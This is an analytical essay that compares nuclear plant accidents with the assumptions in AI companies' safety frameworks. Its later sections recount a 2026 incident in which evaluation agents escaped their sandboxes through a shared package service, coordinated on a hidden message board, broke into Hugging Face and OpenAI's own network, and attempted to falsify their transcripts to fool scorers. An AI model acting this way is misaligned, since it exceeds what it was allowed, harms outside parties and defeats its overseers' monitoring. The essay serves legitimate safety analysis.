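A plant with thirteen generators and several sets of batteries may still have little protection if one event can disable them all. Suppose three safeguards each fail in one emergency out of a hundred, for unrelated reasons. All three then fail together in one emergency out of a million (0.01³). Now suppose that one emergency in a thousand is a flood that disables all of them. The chance of losing everything rises to about one in a thousand, and a fourth safeguard on the same low ground will barely reduce it. Such a shared weakness is hard to remove. Fukushima's three air-cooled generators did not need the seawater pumps, but two of them still relied on equipment in a basement that could flood.

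The earthquake also exceeded what the planners had allowed for. At Unit 2 the ground accelerated by up to 550 gal (centimetres per second squared) in the east–west direction, while a 2008 reassessment had put the maximum at 438. Yet the IAEA found no sign that the shaking damaged the main safety equipment. Japanese engineers had calculated the strength of buildings in several ways and used the most demanding result, which left a wide margin. A small excess matters more in flood protection, because a wall works until the water reaches the top, and a little more water can then ruin everything behind it. Engineers call this a cliff-edge effect. Planners who are unsure of an estimate therefore also need to know what would happen if it were slightly exceeded.

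### Onagawa

The Onagawa plant, about 120 km north of Fukushima Daiichi, faced a wave of about 13 metres on the same day, and all of its reactors shut down safely. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had started from nearly the same estimate as TEPCO. *Tsunami evaluation and countermeasures at Onagawa Nuclear Power Plant*, by two of the company's engineers (Sasagawa and Hirata, 2012), reports that documents and interviews with local people suggested a tsunami of around 3 metres. But the company also consulted a committee of nine outside experts, who warned that an earthquake further south, like those of 869 or 1611, might cause a higher wave than the recent ones. They recommended high ground, and Tohoku Electric built the plant at 14.8 metres, with the important seawater pumps in a well sunk into that ground.

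Later estimates rose to 9.1 metres in 1987 and 13.6 metres in 2002, and the company could accept both without moving the plant. In 2011, the earthquake lowered the ground by about a metre, which left the site less than a metre above the wave. Water came in through a seawater channel and flooded part of a basement.

Tohoku Electric deserves credit for its caution, but its choice was easier than TEPCO's. Its coast had a history of very high tsunamis, and narrow bays there amplify the waves. The company had also compared ground levels and judged a level of about 15 metres the most suitable by the time it consulted the experts. It did not predict the 2011 wave either, but it chose a site that could tolerate a large error in the estimate.

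### What TEPCO knew in 2008

The 2008 calculation gave 15.7 metres, and the floodwater in 2011 reached about 15.5, but the calculation was less certain than this close match suggests. At the time, TEPCO had serious reasons to doubt it. A government disaster council had decided in 2007 not to plan for a large earthquake off Fukushima, because none was known to have happened there. The reconstruction of the tsunami of 869 gave a much lower wave, too low to reach the main buildings. TEPCO also searched for sand left by that tsunami and found some north of the plant but none to the south. An experimental calculation in 2006 had put the chance of a wave above 10 metres at between one in 100,000 and one in a million per year, though TEPCO did not regard this as the true frequency.

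The match was also partly luck. TEPCO's engineers had assumed a magnitude 8.3 earthquake, and the one in 2011 released roughly eleven times as much energy. TEPCO stressed afterwards that several sections of the fault had broken together over about 500 km. Its later studies suggest that waves from different sections reached Fukushima Daiichi almost in step and reinforced one another, a possibility nobody had considered. The waves did not coincide in this way at Fukushima Daini, TEPCO's other plant on that coast, where the tsunami was about 4 metres lower.

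The objection from hindsight is right about the earthquake, but it doesn't excuse the decision to wait, because TEPCO could see that the plant had a problem without believing the figure of 15.7 metres. Both trial calculations, using different earthquakes, gave tsunami heights of about 9 metres at the seawater pumps, which TEPCO had protected against about 6. Losing those pumps would have stopped most of the generators.

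A manager could doubt the estimate and still have a reason to act on it. Suppose, to use illustrative numbers, that a manager in 2008 had thought there was only one chance in ten that the Headquarters was right, and that if it was, such a wave would come once in 1,000 years. The chance in any year would then be 0.1 × 0.001, or one in 10,000, which is about the level of risk that nuclear planners normally take into account.

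Some of the protective measures were already familiar. TEPCO had made buildings at Fukushima Daini watertight after the 2002 reassessment. The owner of the Tokai Daini plant had raised the wall around its seawater pumps in response to a local government's 2007 tsunami scenario, although that was a much smaller change than the 2008 figure would have required. A 1999 flood at the French plant Le Blayais had also shown how water could threaten a reactor. TEPCO could have started on watertight rooms for switchgear and batteries without waiting for the seismologists to agree, though the rooms might not have withstood the 2011 wave.

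The Japanese parliament's investigation commission, NAIIC, was more critical in 2012. Its chairman called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen. This is fair about the plant's weakness against floods, but less fair if it refers to the earthquake, since Japanese scientists had not considered a magnitude 9 earthquake credible there. The IAEA makes the narrower and more defensible criticism that an operator faced with a much higher estimate should take temporary measures while it checks the figure.

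### Three Mile Island

In the 1970s American regulators focused mostly on the sudden break of a large pipe. In such an accident, water pours out of the reactor system, the pressure collapses and emergency pumps refill the core. The accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 was instead a small leak through a valve.

The reactor there kept its cooling water under high pressure so that it would not boil. A tank called the pressurizer, with water at the bottom and steam at the top, controlled the pressure. Operators used the tank's water level to judge how much water the whole system held. In a large pipe break, the pressure and the level both fall. But if steam escapes from the top of the tank, the pressure falls while water surges into the tank, so the level rises even though the system is losing water.

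The *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979), by the Kemeny Commission, describes the sequence. Pressure rose, and a relief valve on the pressurizer opened as intended but then failed to close. A light in the control room indicated that it had closed, because the light was wired to the signal sent to the valve, not to the valve's position. The leak lasted more than two hours. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators saw a high water level in the pressurizer and feared that the system was filling completely, so they cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was then above the water for long periods, and the metal casing failed on about 90% of the fuel rods.

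The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps running, even with the valve stuck open. The equipment was therefore adequate, but the operators' training was also part of the plan, and it had taught them to keep the pressurizer from filling. Like the gauge above the drainage canal in the river town, the pressurizer level was a measure that people had good reason to trust until the water took another route. Mike Derivan, who had been a shift supervisor at another plant, defends the operators in the title of his account, *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The commission criticised some of their decisions, but it also found their training deficient and several of their procedures inadequate. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not silence the unimportant ones.

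The emphasis on large breaks affected licensing as well as training. The plant's owner and the NRC had agreed that after a large break, a significant amount of hydrogen would take weeks to build up in the containment building. In the accident, enough hydrogen formed within ten hours to burn or explode there. The relief valve had also received little scrutiny, because the NRC concentrated its reviews on parts labelled "safety-related". The relief valve was exempt because a second valve behind it could block the leak, and the Kemeny Commission found that the second valve was exempt because the relief valve was in front of it.

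A large government-funded study of reactor safety had already shown in 1974 that small leaks were much more likely than the large break in the design basis and could do as much damage. By the time of the accident, American nuclear plants had operated for a total of more than 400 reactor-years. The commission concluded from the study's figures that an accident like this one should have been expected in that time.

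Three Mile Island was far less harmful than Fukushima because other barriers held. The plant's pipes, tanks and buildings kept in almost all the radioactive iodine that escaped from the fuel. Here the mistaken idea about the accident misled the operators, but those barriers worked without a correct diagnosis.

### Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, nearly the same thing had happened at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open, the pressure fell and the water level in the pressurizer rose. The operators interfered with the emergency pumps, just as those at Three Mile Island would do. This time nothing serious followed. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the operators closed the second valve after about 20 minutes. (Derivan was the supervisor on that shift, so he has a personal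 interest in the defence of the operators at Three Mile Island.)

Both the manufacturer and the NRC investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do in such a case, even though their own staff had warned them. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered, with possible damage to the fuel. The Kemeny Commission said his warning "fell between the cracks". An NRC official pointed out the likely operator error in January 1978, and an engineer at another electricity company sent both organizations an analysis of the misleading water level.

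Because the outcome at Davis-Besse was mild, it was easy to treat the event as only a stuck valve. Such valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before Three Mile Island, but the manufacturer did not tell its customers about those failures or stress them in its training. Operators most needed to learn how their colleagues at Davis-Besse had misread the water level, an error that repairing the valve would not correct. The excuse that the danger was clear only in hindsight is weaker here than at Fukushima. TEPCO's engineers had calculated a wave that nobody had seen on that coast, whereas Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC had a record of the accident happening at low power and a written warning about what it could do at full power.

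## How AI company frameworks take their assumptions from current systems

TEPCO based its first tsunami estimate on a few hundred years of records. AI companies had even less evidence when they wrote the first frontier safety frameworks in 2023 and 2024. No AI model had caused a disaster on the scale they feared, so they reasoned largely from the models they had.

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023. In February 2026, it described the language models of September 2023 as "essentially chat interfaces" (Anthropic, 2026). A person typed a question, the model wrote an answer, and nothing more happened until someone typed again. By 2026, models could browse the web, write and run code, use computers and carry out long tasks by themselves.

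Much of a hazard model follows from assuming that an AI system is a chatbot. If the system can only write text, it does harm only when someone acts on that text, so the danger comes from people with bad intentions. Most of them get access when the company releases the system, which makes release the moment to control. Testers can question the system beforehand, and specialists can tell them which subjects are the most dangerous. The companies did not explain their reasoning in quite this way, and they did look beyond chatbots. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, both included autonomous models in their first lists of risks. Still, five assumptions that suit a chatbot appear throughout the frameworks.

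| Planning assumption | Feature of early systems behind it | Change that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The danger comes from a person with modest resources who misuses the model | The model supplied information, which helps people with little expertise most | Models become useful to experts and states, or do harm that nobody asked for |
| The danger arises at public release | Inside the company, the model only answered its developers' questions | Staff give unreleased models tools, network access and real work |
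| The thing to assess is a single model | A product was one model behind a chat window | Many copies or several models work together |
| Experts can list the kinds of risk in advance | Harm required specialist information, and experts knew which subjects were dangerous | A general ability causes harm by a route that nobody listed |
| Testing at set moments is frequent enough | New abilities came mainly from large training runs, months apart | Better tools and small updates raise a model's ability between tests |

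### A misuser with modest resources

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI set its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons at a model that gives meaningful help to "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field. Google refers to "low to medium resourced actors". Anthropic designed the safeguards it activated in May 2025 mainly against people with relatively modest resources and expertise who want such weapons. This focus made sense for chatbots. Experts already know most of what a chatbot could tell them, and governments can hire experts, so a model that explains laboratory work makes the most difference to people who lack expertise and can't hire someone who has it.

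The same assumption affects how well a company protects a model from theft. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the developer's safeguards. Google recommends the lowest of its framework's three security levels for a model that crosses its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One reason it gives is that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be highly capable thieves. If the model also helped better-equipped groups, that security level might be too low as well.

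Underestimating the attacker in this way is an error of size, like building a flood wall a metre too low. Anthropic has already raised its estimate. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes (Anthropic, 2026). The July 2026 version of its policy includes a threshold for models that would let a "well-resourced team" develop a new weapon without one of the few specialists it would otherwise need. The policy's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes.

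A model that does harm without being asked is a different kind of hazard. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards rely heavily on classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. A classifier that looks for weapons questions will not stop a model from breaking into a computer on its own initiative. In 2025, OpenAI described separate safeguards against "a misaligned model", such as oversight of its actions and limits on the systems it can reach.

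Employees are a harder case because the company has already chosen to trust them. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers its main security standard had to stop. Before that, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders controlled by a state. Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with misuse by its staff. But Anthropic now recommends that developers guard against misuse by any employee, including the chief executive, once models can automate research.

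### Release and internal use

Google assesses a new frontier model against its critical thresholds before the model's first external release. For misuse risks, it requires safeguards on how people use the model "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". This approach fits a model that can't act on its own and that only trusted staff can access, but it fits less well once staff use the model to write the company's software or run its experiments.

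The companies had started to change this before 2026. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) that only employees use, if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems. It also requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High hacking ability. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that Google DeepMind would extend its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research to a potentially destabilizing degree. Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models.

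Each of these rules applies only above some level of ability or scale of use, so a company must still decide which internal work is dangerous, and it can judge wrongly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs of its frontier models, which it considered the riskiest. The company had not monitored every run in which a model used tools, and it widened the monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in.

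### One model at a time

Testers usually examine a model, write a report on it and compare the results with a threshold. Because the model is the unit of assessment, its results can also determine how versions of it are treated. Under OpenAI's rules, if a model is below the High threshold, smaller or adjusted versions ordinarily need no extra safeguards unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in ability.

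However, an agent's ability also depends on its tools and on how many copies are running. Suppose one agent has a 1% chance of completing a difficult attack. A tester who runs it ten times will probably see it fail every time. If 300 copies try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Real copies are not independent, because they tend to get stuck in the same places, which lowers the figure, and may also share what they learn, which would raise it.

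Companies allow for some of this. OpenAI and Google test their models with "scaffolds", software that gives a model tools and organizes its work. But Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts.

Google expects any acceleration in AI research to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". It therefore defines one threshold by whether AI progress has sped up substantially, which covers the whole system. The drawback is that a model can meet this definition only after progress has accelerated. Google's misuse thresholds still describe the help a model gives an attacker.

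### Testing at set moments

Anthropic's first policy called for tests every three months. In October 2024, after finishing a round three days late, Anthropic extended the interval to six months so that its staff would not have to rush. Better tests are worth some delay, but a longer interval requires an earlier warning. If an ability doubles every d months and the tests are T months apart, the company has to raise the alarm when a model reaches this fraction of the dangerous level:

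1 / 2^(T/d)

If an ability doubles every six months, the alarm level is about 71% for tests every three months and 50% for tests every six months. If the ability doubles every three months, the alarm level for tests every six months is 25%. Few dangerous abilities can be measured on such a neat scale, and some may appear suddenly, so a company would want a larger margin than the formula gives.

Anthropic's first policy included a margin meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale. The company later admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish that margin, and that its methods could not predict that far ahead with confidence. Google's alert thresholds serve the same purpose, and Google may test more often if progress uses up the margin too quickly.

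A schedule like this works best when abilities arrive with large new models. By April 2025, OpenAI reported that advances in reasoning could unlock new abilities with less training than before, and that it was releasing models more often as a result. It responded with automated tests for each release covered by its framework, supplemented by slower expert studies. It also treats any single test as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better ways to use models after release. If the timing assumption is the only one that fails, the next test may still reveal the problem, but it would come too late to prevent irreversible harm that happened between tests.

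### How the lists of risks changed

OpenAI's first framework, published on December 18, 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy (OpenAI, 2023). In April 2025 the company introduced its five criteria for tracking a risk and cut the list to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

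OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It said the category did not fit its definition of severe harm, which means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. That is accurate about the framework, but OpenAI kept its ban on using its products for political manipulation and continued to investigate influence campaigns.

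OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a "research category", for risks it studies but does not track as closely. It cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, and secrecy, because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Neither reason means that a nuclear attack would be less severe, and the change partly reflects what a private company can measure.

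OpenAI split model autonomy into three parts. It kept self-improvement on the main list because a rapid acceleration of AI research could be hard to track and impossible to reverse. It made the other two, acting over long periods without human direction and surviving or replicating independently, research categories because their threat models were "not yet sufficiently mature". The Hugging Face break-in the following year had more in common with a model acting over a long period without human direction than with an attack by a malicious user.

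Google DeepMind, by contrast, expanded its list. The first version of its framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research (Google DeepMind, 2024). The second, from February 2025, addressed misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that differ from its developers' (Google DeepMind, 2025). In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, the company added "harmful manipulation", meaning the misuse of a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Flynn and colleagues said the addition built on the company's own research into how AI systems manipulate people.

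Google also expanded the framework to cover models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct them, modify them or shut them down. It expected companies to use such models in their AI development, where actions no one directed could do harm. Axios reported in *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) that some recent models had already schemed and deceived in tests. In April 2026 Google added a lower "tracked" level for models with enough stealth and situational awareness that it could not rule out their significantly undermining human control.

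Google and OpenAI made different decisions about persuasion despite having similar views about the remedy. Google thinks that society can defend itself against manipulation and that the harm would develop relatively slowly, but it treated this as a reason for moderate security and kept the risk on its list. OpenAI cited the need for a response from society as part of its case for dealing with persuasion outside its framework. The difference came largely from how each company defined the scope of its framework. OpenAI's requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy also fits persuasion poorly, because people whom a model has persuaded may not think there is any harm to remedy.

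### How assumptions become hard to change

Once a company has built tests for a domain, it can more easily keep that domain on its list of tracked risks. OpenAI's biological tests, which specialists developed, cover five stages from the first idea to the release of a weapon. The company also uses biological tests as indicators for chemical weapons. Such tests give a company results for each new model to compare with a threshold, which it lacks for risks without tests. Because OpenAI tracks only measurable risks, its existing tests can influence which risks it tracks. One reason it gave for making self-improvement a separate category was that it already measured self-improvement separately. British health officials worked within similar limits when they reviewed the evidence on masks and school closures only for influenza.

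Safeguards that a company has already paid for and staffed have a similar effect. To counter the well-resourced weapons team, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as those it activated in 2025 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting the threat. For the industry as a whole, it recommends a higher standard that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat. Anthropic acknowledges this gap and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide standard alone. Safeguards designed for one attacker have become the starting point for dealing with a stronger one, although it is reasonable to extend a filter that works. OpenAI likewise expects most releases to need few new safeguards because it can reuse old ones.

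Changing course can be very disruptive. When OpenAI strengthened its internal safeguards in the summer of 2026, it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It estimated that the new monitoring would increase the computing power needed for the work it covers by about 20%. TEPCO had faced the same problem with physical structures once it had built its reactors on low ground.

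Companies also borrow from one another. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones, as Anthropic had hoped. OpenAI acknowledges that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that a framework by Meta helped inform its criteria for tracking risks. Borrowing spreads good ideas to companies that might not have developed them, but it also makes agreement among twelve frameworks weaker evidence than agreement among twelve independent judgements. If all of them have copied the same mistake, they can fail together. GovAI also worries that companies could follow Anthropic's 2026 rewrite in another way, by using it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

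Laws built on company frameworks can make an assumption even harder to change. When lawmakers turn a company's categories into legal definitions, the company has to keep reporting on them even if its experts have changed their minds, and a correction may have to wait for a legislature. Anthropic limits this problem by keeping legal definitions out of its own policy, so it can change that policy freely. OpenAI's document on legal requirements draws on the Preparedness Framework, so its legal compliance now also relies on choices made in 2025. Laws can also push companies to drop an old assumption. For example, Stelling and colleagues point out that California requires frameworks to address internal use.

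### Scoring the frameworks

A December 2025 study by the organization SaferAI is the most detailed check so far on whether companies have written down a way to find and correct such errors. The researchers scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, and supported each of the 780 scores with quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement. They also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practice that any of the twelve had committed to on each criterion.

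| Part of risk management | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Applying safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Anthropic scored highest overall and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A combination of the companies' best practices would score 54%. A weak company could improve its governance a great deal by copying others, but it would gain less from copying their analysis, in which companies decide how much risk is acceptable and which test results should trigger a response. The combined best practices would score only 39% on analysis.

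Most companies' near-zero scores on finding unknown risks are for open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers without a fixed list. Google, for instance, promises to keep assessing whether other kinds of severe risk may arise, but its framework gives no procedure for doing this. OpenAI's 2023 framework treated unknown risks as something to look for in their own right. Under the 2025 version, the company instead updates its list of risks periodically or when it learns significant new information.

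Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. Stelling and colleagues wanted this stated as a probability and a severity. For example, a company might say it will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its models cause a thousand deaths. It could then ask which abilities would exceed that limit and how effective its safeguards would have to be. OpenAI puts a number on severity but gives no maximum probability, promising only to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Without a limit, nobody can tell whether a threshold is too high, even if the company has measured the model perfectly.

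These scores need some caution, since the researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. The criteria came from earlier work led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study. Nuclear regulators and airlines had decades of accidents to learn from, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in so young a field. Google and Anthropic have since revised their frameworks. But the near-zero result on unknown risks is hard to attribute to strict grading, and a company doesn't need decades of accident data to write down who will look for hazards its framework has missed, and how often.

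### The case for a fixed list

The companies have a reasonable answer in their own documents. A framework has to name hazards that testers can look for, so OpenAI tracks a risk only if it has an identifiable path to severe harm and a test that closely matches that path. The list of hazards is also supposed to change. OpenAI and Anthropic call their policies living documents, and Google reviews its framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to doubt the framework. METR found a policy on updates in all twelve frameworks.

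Anthropic has used this freedom, issuing five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. In May it revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to match the threat more closely. Not every revision corrects an assumption, and in the February rewrite Anthropic also gave up its commitment to pause unilaterally. Still, being able to make small corrections within weeks is a considerable advantage when compared with British ministers, who kept the same influenza strategy for almost fifteen years.

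The argument for revision works only if something prompts the company to revise its framework in time. A higher score on an existing test will prompt a revision, but a hazard the framework doesn't list may not show up in any test until it has caused harm.

Even when a framework lists a danger, a model can pose that danger before the company finishes a planned revision. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the revision was unfinished in August 2026 and that most of the document still dated back to 2023. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold in hacking.

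## Safeguards on public products, danger inside the company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. No customer had access to these agents, and no employee had told them to attack anyone. OpenAI had monitors and filters that could have caught much of what the agents did, but it was running them on other work. A month later, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months its filters against biological weapons had failed to cover about 50,000 contractors. Both companies had safeguards that worked but did not cover the place where the danger arose.

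### What OpenAI left to the sandbox

Before July, OpenAI's automated monitors checked a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, for signs of misbehaviour. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors covered many of the training runs for its most capable models and most of the work that employees gave to coding agents. OpenAI had prioritized monitoring this work because it can give a capable model access to tools, sensitive systems and a network at once.

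The cybersecurity evaluations appeared to lack one feature that made other work risky, a network connection. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to give an agent no route to the internet. If the sandbox held, a misbehaving agent could damage little beyond its practice target, and monitoring it would seem less urgent. The safety of the evaluations therefore depended on the sandbox, because without it they had every feature that made the other work risky.

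OpenAI had also switched off several other safeguards on purpose. The evaluation at the centre of the incident, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Classifiers on OpenAI's public products block such requests, so a model tested behind them would look weaker than it is. The agents also ran without the standing instructions to stay within the task that OpenAI uses in its public products, and without "auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before the first one takes them. Some could reason for far longer than any customer's agent can. Most of these choices help testers find the upper limit of a model's ability, but they also meant that OpenAI tested hacking with fewer protections than it gave customers doing routine office work.

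A research prototype that no customer would ever use did most of the damage. In its technical report, OpenAI describes the prototype as about the size of its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol and trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a small number of employees used it. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, with weaker protections than the version on sale. A company that waits until release to examine its models closely would never have done so for the prototype.

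### From the first notes to the alarm

Agents in the sandboxes sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use a shared internal service that stored packages. The agents used this service first to communicate with each other and later to get out of the sandboxes. The first signs appeared in training runs, well before the evaluation that led to the attack. On 12 May, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note in the service asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found notes there and began to leave their own.

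| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April to 26 May | Left files in the package service, then notes to one another, and finally reached the internet through it | One internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May |
| 26 to 27 June | Took administrator control of the service and scanned the research network | Investigated an alarm, traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run did not have to stop |
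| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Found the administrator break-in, rebuilt the service and restarted the evaluations |
| 8 to 13 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 13 to 19 July | Turned to OpenAI's own research network and took administrator control of part of it | Received an alarm on 19 July and began to stop the evaluation |

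The alarm on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own network. The agents had first extracted secrets from Hugging Face eight days earlier, and Hugging Face had already announced a break-in by an unknown attacker. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's staff connected the agents to the break-in on 20 July, when they found that the agents had collected some of the credentials Hugging Face had replaced after the attack. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone, its staff might have learned of the agents' role only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found an OpenAI address among the traces of the attack.

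OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or did not see why it mattered, although one team had noticed it in May and responders had come across it in June. They repaired what had visibly broken by removing a shared password, blocking the route the agents had used and reporting the flaw to the company that makes the software. Within two days of the rebuild, agents were back on the internet by another route.

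The rebuild had also erased the message board. But the research model had been in training while the board existed, and its agents soon made a new one by a different method. When OpenAI reviewed the training records, it found that the model had increasingly probed its surroundings during one run and had sometimes earned a reward by doing so. Serious cases of unauthorized communication between agents had also increased. Babcock & Wilcox had made a similar mistake after Davis-Besse, when it concentrated on the stuck valve rather than on what the operators had learned to do.

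### What the missing safeguards might have changed

ExploitGym has 898 tasks. Before the incident, none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them, or 22%, and some of those may be impossible because not every software flaw can serve as a way in. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from the 198. Compared with a task that some model had solved, an unsolved task was this many times as likely to come up:

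(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

A safety test with only solvable tasks could therefore have made the same model look far less dangerous. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked on a task, the more likely they were to join the board.

OpenAI describes the incident as "an outlier scenario involving a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. These conditions were not rare individually, though the combination may have been. More than a fifth of the tasks were unsolved. The notes in May began with agents whose tasks depended on files they could not reach, and OpenAI concedes that it is hard to ensure every task can be solved as intended when training on this scale. It had deliberately trained the prototype to be persistent and to collaborate.

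After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks computer systems outside its task during ExploitGym. Running the model with the public ChatGPT's software and standing instructions could cut that rate more than 100-fold. This suggests that OpenAI gave up much protection in the evaluations, perhaps needlessly. An instruction to stay within the task would not obviously spoil a measurement of hacking ability the way a classifier would.

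But reducing the rate a hundredfold does not necessarily reduce the harm by the same factor. OpenAI's test measures how single agents behave, while the damage depended heavily on how they worked together. About 700 agents joined the attack. If only seven had, they might never have found one another, and the attack might not have happened. Or one of them might have got out and shared what it learned, as one agent did in July when it posted 14 sets of Hugging Face credentials for the others to use.

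OpenAI also estimates that its chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is for the late-August version of the monitoring system, which OpenAI had expanded and revised, so it doesn't show what the July version would have caught. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, and on 27 June they had received an alarm, found the cause and let the evaluation continue. A new rule at OpenAI may matter as much as the wider monitoring. Responders who receive one of the most severe alerts should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

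### METR's investigation

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour while its own investigation was under way. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

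OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. About 1,200 of them found the message board, and roughly 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. These agents worked together. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that could teach the group something. Together, the agents achieved results that none could have achieved alone, and a company that tested one agent at a time would miss this ability.

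METR and OpenAI differ on why the agents attacked. In its technical report, OpenAI presents the attack mainly as an attempt to cheat by finding the solutions. METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they had found a way to generate the correct answer for any task. They kept going because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents gained nothing by breaking into another company. OpenAI includes this in its shorter public account, so the disagreement is more about emphasis than fact.

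The emphasis still affects which remedy looks sufficient. If the agents wanted an answer key, OpenAI could hide the key better and remove the impossible tasks. Hiding the key better would not help if they wanted to deceive the scorer, because they were then working against the checks people use to see what a model has done. METR found that agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small successful falsifications. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two findings may concern different records, but the reliability of those logs matters a great deal because OpenAI is now relying more heavily on monitoring.

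At least some of the agents saw that they were doing something wrong. Some wrote that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway. One hesitated until another agent posted "GO" on the board, which it treated as authorization. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

METR's investigation mainly covered 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's network and the company's response. The researchers had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. METR took no payment, but it used free credits for OpenAI's models worth around $400,000. It also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting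 investigators influenced some of its drafting decisions. METR did not check OpenAI's report, so nobody outside the company has confirmed the report's account of the missed signs in the same depth.

### The case for a security lapse

Some security specialists see a more ordinary failure. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, stresses that staff missed warning signs despite evidence of suspicious behaviour. Much else supports this view. Many workloads shared one password, and a single service connected agents that OpenAI wanted to keep apart. The company's framework had described safeguards against misaligned models since 2025, so on this reading OpenAI knew about the hazard but guarded against it badly.

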